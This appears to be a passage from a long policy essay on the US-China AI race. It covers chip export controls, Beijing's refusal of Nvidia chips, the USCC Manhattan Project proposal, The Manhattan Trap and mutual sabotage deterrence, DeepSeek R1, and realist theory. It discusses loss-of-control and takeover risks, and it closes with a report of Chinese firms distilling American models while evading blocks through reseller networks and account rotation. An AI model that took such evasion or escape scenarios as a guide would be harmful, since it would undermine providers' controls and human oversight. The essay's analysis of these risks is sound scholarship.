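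Sullivan's speech attracted attention in Chinese state media. Lamb (2022), a columnist for the state broadcaster CGTN, discussed it that November alongside an American strategy document that he accused of a "Cold War mentality". But he was writing in English for foreign readers, and the controls were already in force. Showing that the speech influenced Chinese policy would require a Chinese planning document that cited it.

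Cases where only the policy or only the rhetoric changed are more revealing. In April 2023 the United States softened its rhetoric but left the controls unchanged. At an event hosted by Brookings (2023), Sullivan said that the United States was protecting a "small yard" of technologies with a "high fence", and denied that this was a technology blockade. Within three months Beijing had acted against Micron and restricted gallium and germanium. The milder language evidently did not placate Beijing, although the Dutch and Japanese restrictions had meanwhile made its position worse. The episode is also consistent with cheap talk. Sullivan could have called the controls tailored whether or not he wanted to contain China, so Chinese officials had little reason to revise their opinion.

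Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the controls. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the remark so angered Chinese officials that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. The essay connects the anger to the memory of the opium trade, which British gunships forced China to accept in the nineteenth century.

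This is the strongest evidence in the history of the controls that words mattered, because Beijing's conduct hardened even though the policy had moved in China's favour. It isn't conclusive, since Chinese regulators had also summoned Nvidia that July over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 that might let outsiders track or disable it, and the government wanted customers for its own chipmakers. Lutnick's remark may have caused the refusal or only given Beijing an opportunity to refuse. He had also revealed something about the policy's purpose, and if the United States was selling chips to make China dependent on them, Beijing had a reason to decline them however politely the offer was worded.

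A third comparison is the November 2026 rule, in which the Commerce Department tightened the controls in much blander language. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires one for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

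The announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is about closing a loophole, despite its grand title. It does not name China or mention maintaining a lead, and in it BIS promises to promote American technology abroad for legitimate commercial use.

Beijing was just as angry. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Both ministries objected to the restrictions rather than the wording. Beijing also responds this way outside AI. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against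 US generally restrained* (2026) describes how in August it had answered measures by American telecommunications and homeland security officials with limits on exports of drone parts and other steps.

So the same controls in different language would probably have met much the same response in 2022. China would still have lost the chips, and it would still have had metals that American companies needed. The speech may have mattered by telling Beijing early that the limits would not ease as technology advanced. Without it, Chinese officials might have waited a year or two to see whether the United States would return to the sliding scale, but they would have learned the answer when Washington tightened the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. "As large of a lead as possible" was a statement of policy, and the government's actions would soon have revealed that aim however it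 was worded.

### A slower rival or a more determined one

Defenders of the controls can accept nearly all of this. They argue that a rival with fewer chips is weaker, however resentful it may be. Their argument rests on the deterrence model, under which restraint would have earned no goodwill and China would have used the chips to arm. Sullivan wrote in Foreign Affairs that there is "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms" in China and that civilian breakthroughs flow directly to the security services. If that is right, it makes little difference that most of the chips would have gone to companies that make shopping and video apps.

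Paul Triolo, one of the translators of China's 2017 plan, disputes this in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He writes that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the army, and that American officials have largely misunderstood how China combines military and civilian technology. The two men differ partly because Triolo is describing what the companies do now, while Sullivan is concerned with what the state could make them do later. The state could order a company with no military contracts to do military work, but the same is true to some degree of American companies, and Chinese planners can draw the same inference about them.

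Triolo mainly argues that the controls backfired. Huawei set out to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, and Triolo reports that even Schmidt now more or less admits that the controls accelerated Chinese technology. This is plausible because before 2022 Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips when they could buy Nvidia's, whatever the government preferred. By cutting off the better product, the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers that years of subsidies had not. But Beijing's drive for self-reliance in chips is much older than the controls, and nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have progressed without them.

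Defenders also have evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI development. Jack Clark of Anthropic, an AI company that supports the controls, argued in May 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. In July 2026, nearly four years after the controls began, Chinese analysts described a "frontier training bottleneck", and Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, said that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

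Both sides could therefore be right about the facts. The controls may have slowed China for some years but made it more able to supply itself afterwards. If so, whether they were worthwhile depends on when decisive AI arrives, and someone who expects it within a few years will value the delay. Triolo notes that some supporters now think the controls could take a decade to give American developers a clear advantage. He expects China's chip industry to have made huge progress by then.

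He also describes harms that do not depend on who is ahead. He thinks the controls have blocked progress towards international rules on AI safety, which would achieve little without China. And since the best AI chips come from Taiwan, he fears that Beijing might act against the island if it believed American companies were using those chips to reach AGI first. He calls the idea of an arms race to AGI "what now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy". His case is strong on mistrust, given Xi's words in 2023, but weaker on AGI, because he concedes that officials in Beijing have probably not thought through the American belief that whoever reaches AGI first will win.

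### The H200 offer

If fear of American controls was driving Beijing, relaxing them should have calmed it, and the Trump administration's policy offers a rough test. After a summit with Xi in late 2025, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor for training and running advanced models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington began considering export applications individually in January 2026, with a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States. Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

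Beijing then stopped its own companies from buying the chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that the government restricted purchases to make China self-sufficient. In July, it told several companies that they could have limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. That month, an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

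By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington allowed them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect demand for domestic chips. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason. Washington had issued its rule on foreign data centres the day before.

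This result is hard to explain with a simple version of the spiral model. The United States eased its most resented policy, but China did not slow its chip programme or even accept most of the chips. A supporter of the deterrence model would say that Beijing had always wanted technological independence and that American pressure was never the cause.

But the offer was poor reassurance, if it was meant as reassurance at all. Nvidia had lobbied for it for months, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Washington could also withdraw the licences at any time. It had already blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and then allowed them again in July. A government that wanted only security, and had learned in 2022 that its supplier could cut it off, would have good reason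 to avoid depending on that supplier again, even after the controls were eased.

A state sprinting to reach superintelligence before the United States would surely have wanted 600,000 of the best chips it could legally buy, even if buying them hurt Huawei. China's leaders turned them down to protect their own industry and let their AI companies go short, which suggests that they feared dependence more than falling behind that year. This doesn't show that they are security-seeking, because a patient expansionist would also want a chip supply that no enemy could cut off. An offer that Washington could not revoke without harming itself would be a better test of which they are, but neither Biden nor Trump made one.

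## The 2024 proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI

Sullivan's 2022 speech was about keeping a lead in chips and other basic technologies. In November 2024 an official American body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), proposed a race to AGI itself, advising Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission had written in 2017 of a Chinese plan for technological dominance. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

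The proposal appears in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The commissioners wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which would put the project's orders ahead of other customers'. Their recommendation did not cover how to keep control of an AGI once built. In an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, acknowledged "risks along the way" but said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week."

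When Kuiken gave that interview in February 2025, the commissioners were still circulating their report among lawmakers. The proposal was therefore nearly a case of rhetoric without policy, although the US was tightening chip controls in the same months. If China had begun a crash programme in response, that would have been good evidence that rhetoric alone can start a race.

### The evidence that China was racing

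On the day the report came out, another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir.

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for grounds for this claim. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that its nearly 800 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always where the commissioners recommend that the United States build it. The commissioners had gathered plenty of evidence about Chinese AI, including the 2017 plan, the state chip funds, a national network of data centres and about 50 companies developing models. They also cited the "AI+" initiative that Premier Li Qiang announced in March 2024, but it aimed to spread digital technology through traditional industries. This evidence shows that China wanted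 a strong AI industry, which nobody disputed. Lovely pointed out that the 2017 plan's 2030 target for the industry was only a little above an ordinary market forecast, whereas some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person in a year.

Lovely also found that the commissioners had referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and had defined AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest human minds, so it is unclear what would count as winning their race. These errors are a reason to doubt their technical judgement, but they have little bearing on what China intended. Lovely claimed only that the commissioners had not shown that China was racing, and did not claim to know that it was not.

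Some of the commissioners' own evidence weakened the case for a race. USCC put the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, and cited estimates that Chinese companies were one or two years behind. It also described Chinese rules that require developers to test their models on at least 20,000 questions to show that the answers are politically safe. A government desperate to reach AGI first would be more likely to waive such rules. The commissioners recommended going faster even though they had described a security dilemma. They wrote that Beijing's push for self-sufficiency came partly from "an international environment they perceive as increasingly hostile", and that export controls had spurred China to spend more on chips.

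Kuiken's argument was harder to refute than Helberg's. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This reasoning does not require evidence that China is racing, and it makes sense if coming second would be ruinous. But officials in Beijing could reason the same way, and after November 2024 they could also point to an American commission that had publicly called for a race. If both governments act on this reasoning, both will race even if neither wants to.

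### A lead that buys time

The commissioners said little about why it would be safer for the United States to build AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had offered a reason in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that AI systems might then improve so quickly that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

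Rendall and colleagues quote the core of Aschenbrenner's argument, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months to make sure it can control its systems and still be in front, which a country that is only a week ahead cannot do. Aschenbrenner also had a plan for ending the race, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

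He was right that a country with no lead can't pause without falling behind. But if a few months are decisive, a government that spends nine months of a one-year lead on safety gives up most of the advantage it raced for, just when its rival is working hardest to catch up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US government would want to pause. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

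The deal has a similar weakness, because China would have to rely on a promise that the United States could soon break without consequences. Chinese leaders might well not believe the promise and decide to act while they still could. Aschenbrenner foresaw this danger, and he meant the offer partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage.

He warned about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for the race. He did not think that China had already joined it.

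### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the commission's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They did not try to show that the advocates' assumptions were wrong. Instead they accepted them and worked out what else would follow:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
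2. Governments understand this, and they care above all about their own survival.
3. A government that sees a rival close to superintelligence will therefore regard the rival's project as a threat to its existence.
4. It will try to steal the technology and, if it cannot, to stop the project by sabotage or military attack.
5. The state that races will therefore either lose its lead to thieves or risk a war.

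Katzke and Futerman considered three reasons a rival might not attack. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but rivals could watch its construction sites, energy use and supply chains. Or the rival might think it could win without attacking, but that would require a very close race, in which the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

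The first assumption is open to doubt. Fearon thinks states would still be unable to carry out a disarming strike even with AGI. If AI's military benefits arrive gradually, other states can copy them and keep up. Katzke and Futerman can accept this objection, since it would also remove the main reason for racing.

Katzke and Futerman's assumption that Beijing understands the stakes is weaker. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. An advocate of racing could then argue that China will eventually pay attention, so the United States should use the time before it does to build a lead China can't close. Katzke and Futerman's reply that there is no need to race a rival who isn't racing does not address this argument. But a huge project funded by Congress would likely get China's attention.

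Even if the United States reached AGI first, it would need a plan for what to do next, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern noted in a comment that Lovely added to his article. In Gwern's scenario, the United States reaches AGI a year before China, and China's leaders, seeing that it is possible, declare an emergency and start their own crash programme. The United States would then have a year to sabotage that programme, bomb it, buy China off or just enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubted that the advocates of racing had decided which of these to do.

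The hardest part of the argument to believe is that a rival would launch a military attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might expect to get away with a limited strike on data centres or chip factories. They cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. However, people who play such a game already take advanced AI seriously, and real leaders may not. The risk would probably grow over time. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves.

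Theft is more plausible. Soviet spies obtained key information from the original Manhattan Project, and a thief today could copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Katzke and Futerman expect tighter security to create other problems, because intense surveillance would deter talented researchers and gathering the work in one place would make it easier to attack. China would still need chips to run a stolen model, and the export controls have limited its supply, so theft alone would not erase the whole American lead.

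The trap is therefore a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which needs a long, secure lead that the rival can see but does nothing about. It counts less against racing in general, because a rival may be too sceptical or too cautious to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also give two reasons why winning might be worthless. First, an AI system that could defeat any army would be the worst system to lose control of, and the sudden leap in ability that would make it decisive would leave the least time to learn how to control it. Second, if its owners did keep control, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's institutions. Anyone who wants America to win in order to protect democracy would have to explain why those people would give up that power.

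### How much trust would restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If *p* is again the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A state should therefore hold back if *p* is at least 1/9, or about 11%, compared with 67% in the opening section's game. Because a state needs so little confidence in its rival's restraint, Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect inspections could support an agreement.

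The result depends on their payoffs, one of which seems inconsistent with the rest of their argument. They assume that states see being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome, yet in the game it is only one point worse than a race. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, a state needs to be 58% confident that its rival will also hold back. At −100 it needs to be 93% confident, which would require very good inspections.

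Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. In one of their examples, American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If the leaders consider the two disasters equally bad, they will build it. An agreement would have to lower their estimate of the chance that China will build it.

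Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general is hard to police, but they are optimistic about policing superintelligence projects, which they think would stand out because they would need the very largest data centres. This is less reassuring because companies also use huge data centres to train commercial models. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably make it possible, in the long run, to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Katzke and Futerman concede that this would make control harder.

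### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against trying to win the AI race outright and proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Schmidt had chaired the commission that told Congress in 2021 that China was determined to win the race. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, the paper compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

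Hendrycks and his co-authors called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking data centres. Every government would expect this, so none would try. They feared that without such a deterrent, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seemed worse.

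Katzke and Futerman treat sabotage as a danger of racing, while Hendrycks and his co-authors treat the threat of it as a reason not to race. Both arguments depend on governments believing that a nuclear power would attack another's AI project. Rendall and colleagues write that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed, and cite analysts who think mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. If those analysts are right, the deterrent fails, and so does the military argument in The Manhattan Trap, though its warnings about theft and loss of control still apply.

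The threat would be hard to use even if governments believed it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but from outside, a data centre training a better commercial model looks much like one training a superintelligence. A state could strike too early and start a conflict over a commercial model, or wait for certainty and act too late. Deterrence could also create a new security dilemma. A state that only wanted to protect its AI industry from sabotage might bury or scatter its data centres, but a state preparing to seize a monopoly would do the same.

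One advantage of deterrence over an agreement is that it does not require the two governments to trust each other. But inspections would give them better information before either had to decide whether to attack.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned about race narratives in 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book. By then he thought that much of what Americans were saying about China was untrue, and this worried him more than what the narrative might do in future.

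The fiction in Ó hÉigeartaigh's title is the claim that China is racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting global dominance. In a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that some of these people probably believe it while others may be exaggerating, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh does not reject the idea of superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues quote his conditions for a race to end in lasting dominance, which include AI being able to speed up AI research and the leader being able, beyond some point, to hold or extend its lead indefinitely. He considers it "plausible" that AI will eventually reach such a point.

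If superintelligence is possible, a mistaken belief that China is racing to build it could become true, because Chinese leaders who came to share the American view of the technology would have a strong reason to start racing. If superintelligence were impossible, the mistake would still waste money and sour relations, but China would have nothing to race for.

American talk of a Manhattan Project for AGI could influence rival governments because it suggests both that well-informed people in a leading AI country think AGI is achievable and enormously valuable, and what they would do with it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman observe that such statements give Chinese and Russian leaders clear reason to worry. In the opening section's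 example, an announcement changed only what the listener believed about its rival. A proposal for a Manhattan Project also changes what the listener believes about AGI's feasibility and value, so it could move even a government that had never thought the United States friendly.

The original Manhattan Project is a partial precedent. Gwern notes that its initial purpose was to beat Hitler to the atomic bomb. Its leaders carried on after it became obvious that Germany had no serious rival project, and their success ensured that other countries, above all the Soviet Union, would want a bomb too. It is less certain that a proposal would have the same effect as a working weapon, and Chinese leaders may come to believe in superintelligence anyway by watching AI improve.

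### Does Beijing want AGI?

The Chinese government's published policy is mostly about using AI. In August 2025, the State Council turned AI+ into a detailed national programme, with targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Officials could meet these targets with systems well short of AGI. That October, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) called for the full implementation of AI+.

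In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership body, said China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind behind today's chatbots. The statement shows interest, but it is weak evidence of a race.

A crash programme would also need to concentrate computing power, but China has spread its supply widely. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained in July 2024 that the country had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. According to USCC, at least 16 local governments were giving companies vouchers for time on state-run data centres. China's closest equivalent to a central project is a scheme to build data centres in the west, where energy is cheap, and connect them to users in the crowded east. By June 2024 the government had invested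 about $6.2 billion in it, and other investors more than $28 billion. Beijing designed this network to serve many users and develop poorer regions, though it could one day dedicate the network to a single AGI project.

The physicist Steve Hsu reached a similar conclusion after meeting investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024. Gwern's summary of Hsu's account says there was "no Chinese Manhattan Project". According to the summary, nobody would risk a billion dollars on training one model without clear backing from the top, and people were confident that China could catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough. The account is second-hand and reflects one visitor's conversations, but Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in technology, so he had no obvious reason to play down its efforts.

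The clearest signs of change have come from companies. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies aiming at superintelligence, citing its chief executive's statement that AGI was now the company's main objective. In October 2025, NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Alibaba's goal does not show that the Chinese government shares it, although the government could adopt it later or direct the company's work. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to set this goal, because its American competitors had already done so.

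Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that China is racing, partly because they did not see there the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips fits this assessment. A secret Chinese programme remains possible, but its energy use and construction would reveal it, as they would an American one.

There is little evidence that American talk of AGI has changed Chinese policy. The USCC reports that in March 2023 the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up technological self-reliance, but this was more than a year before the commission's proposal and concerned restrictions on technology. Rendall and colleagues warn that the race narrative may draw China in, citing *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, a 2024 essay in Palladium. The essay covers China's mineral controls, which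 were also a reaction to policy.

Helberg's claim that China was racing to AGI was therefore probably false when he made it. Self-fulfilling prophecies also start out false, but two years later his claim had not clearly come true. Chinese officials may have given the proposal little weight because the commission could only advise Congress. If so, they were more sceptical of an American wish list than many Americans had been of the Chinese one in 2017.

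## DeepSeek and the reply that the rival's conduct drives the competition

On 20 January 2025, two months after the USCC proposed its Manhattan Project, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Within a week an American investor had called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In the earlier cases, American commentary often ran ahead of what China had done, but this time it followed a Chinese achievement.

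People who doubt that race rhetoric matters can make a strong case from the DeepSeek episode. They say governments compete because of what their rivals do and can do, and would compete just as hard if nobody used the word "race".

### What DeepSeek built

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek made it from V3, a general-purpose model it had released in late December. The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the central experiment, in which researchers gave an early version of V3 questions with checkable answers, had it attempt each one 16 times, and scored the attempts mainly on whether the final answer was right. Training then made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that beat the group's average. Nobody showed the model how to solve the problems. Its score on AIME, a competition for strong American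 high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's writing mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further training to produce R1.

OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, only four months earlier, but the USCC had just cited estimates that Chinese companies were one or two years behind. DeepSeek had also trained V3 on the H800, a processor Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 chip controls. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that anyone could use and build on R1 for free, although DeepSeek did not release its training data.

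The reported $5.6 million cost of training V3 caused more alarm than any other figure. Some people put it at a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, but it covers only the rental price of the processors. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper about another openly released model, cites DeepSeek's figure and explains what such totals can miss, including repeated runs to find good settings and constant testing. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could nearly match the best American models, but much weaker evidence that it could do so for almost nothing.

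### A week of alarm

Investors panicked only after they had known the cost of V3 for a month and had been able to try R1 for a week. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted his "Sputnik moment" remark on 26 January, according to NTD's *Trump Says China’s DeepSeek a ‘Wake-Up Call’ for US Tech Companies*. The next day Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as McKenna (2025) reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. It was the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, though Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% the day after.

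Politicians reacted on the day of the crash. Chuck Schumer told the Senate that without leadership from Congress "we are going to fall behind", and that the news was precisely why he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress (Schumer, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He referred to "today's announcement" from China, though R1 was a week old. Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a wake-up call. But Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025) reports that he also called a cheaper way of building AI "a positive", because American companies might find the same solution and save billions.

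Meyer (2025) wrote that the Trump administration appeared to have been blindsided. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which he had done on the day R1 came out. Two days after the crash, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut American ties with Chinese AI, and in early February two members of the House proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices.

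Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, argued that DeepSeek's model might threaten Nvidia and the export controls less than many assumed. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) thought everyone could end up better off if American companies and policymakers learned the right lessons, but he also thought a start-up's success against the large technology companies raised difficult questions.

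R1 changed the mood in Washington more clearly than it changed policy. The government had tightened its chip controls in December, and Trump had announced Stargate, a privately financed data-centre project worth up to $500 billion, on 21 January. The decision in April to block sales of Nvidia's H20 chip is the most likely exception. So the reply faces the same difficulty as the claim about rhetoric, because anyone who says that Chinese achievements drive American policy must show that the policy would have been different without them.

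### Judging a rival by what it can do

The theoretical case for ignoring rhetoric comes from John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014), he starts from the premise that no authority above states can rescue one from attack. Every state has some ability to harm others. Other states can see and count its weapons, but they cannot see its leaders' intentions or know who will lead it in ten years. A state that wants to survive will therefore prepare for what its rivals could do, and the safest position is to be much stronger than they are. On this view, an American official in January 2025 did not need to know why DeepSeek had built R1. China now had such models, its army could use them, and a later government might use them in ways the present one did not intend.

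Sebastian Rosato goes further in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He considers ways states might work out each other's intentions and rejects them all. Democracies, he argues, have been no more peaceful than other states. States rarely disarm enough to prove peaceful intentions, because that would leave them exposed. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments could not agree on which weapons were defensive. A state's past conduct is a guide only if its leaders, goals and circumstances stay the same, which they do not. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), Rosato concludes that great powers are always in the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. Mearsheimer still agrees. In his 2026 article *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, quoted in an India's World piece of the same name, he writes,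 "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

Neither Rosato nor Mearsheimer denies that there is a spiral. Rosato expects each country's preparations to frighten the other, and thought this had already begun under President Obama. The two men disagree with critics of the race narrative about whether talking differently can stop the spiral.

One answer is that a capability has to be interpreted before it can prompt a policy. The political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that states do not react mechanically but interpret each other's behaviour in light of history and political choices. In 1939 Britain feared Germany and hoped for help from the United States, although American industry was far larger. The response to R1 also supports this objection. Mearsheimer relies on capabilities being material and countable, but investors could not decide from one day to the next what R1 meant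 for a company worth $3 trillion. Trump saw R1 as a possible saving, Schumer saw it as a threat to America's lead, and Sacks saw it as a vindication.

A second weakness is that uncertainty alone is not enough reason for a state to race. Mearsheimer writes that even a small chance of malign intentions makes states fear each other. In the opening section's assurance game, though, a state holds back as long as it is at least 67% sure that its rival will too. A 1% chance of being exploited would justify racing only if holding back alone were worth −97 or less, in a game whose other outcomes are worth between 2 and 4. Slenzok similarly argues in a 2025 article that Mearsheimer's assumptions lead to a relentless pursuit of dominance only if states want absolute security, and that this is implausible.

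Some people believe that coming second in AI would be a catastrophe on that scale. If they are right, Mearsheimer's conclusion follows even for states that mostly trust each other. But how bad coming second would be is a judgement about the future of the technology, which nobody can settle by counting China's models and data centres. Politicians who use race slogans are trying to influence that judgement. For AI, the argument from capabilities therefore depends on a belief spread by the race narrative itself.

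These answers weaken the claim that R1 dictated an American response more than they weaken Mearsheimer's main prediction, which concerns the long run. He wrote that he was forecasting how China would behave once it was about as rich and well armed as the United States, not in the immediate future. Interpretation could change how fast two such countries compete and over what, but they might still compete. Milder language would then gain time, which is useful if the danger is a hurried race over the next few years.

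### If the rival really is expansionist

Randall Schweller made a different argument against the security dilemma in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). He argued that if every state wanted only security, they would have little to fear from one another, as in a town with police officers and no robbers. States arm because some of them might be predators. If a predator really is present, its neighbours have understood the situation correctly and are defending themselves, rather than being trapped in a tragic misunderstanding.

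A hawk can use Mearsheimer's argument or Schweller's but will have trouble using both. Mearsheimer's depends on intentions being unknowable, while Schweller's requires the hawk to show that China's intentions are known and bad. China's past conduct might show this, but Rosato thinks past conduct is weak evidence of intentions.

The conduct that hawks cite is serious. Prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, in 2024 with stealing plans for the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. China's State Council made transferring civilian AI to the army one of the main tasks of its 2017 plan. In June 2025 an anonymous American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. The Chinese army could also have used R1 without DeepSeek's help, since the company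 had published the model for anyone to use.

The best recent evidence concerns the copying of American models. Developers commonly train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation, but American companies forbid customers to build competing products this way. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes billions of tokens (fragments of text) extracted since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies bought access through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", spread their requests over many accounts, and switched routes automatically when blocked. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on a large amount of data from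 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies call the copying the core of these companies' strategy and say it went on "likely with Chinese government awareness".

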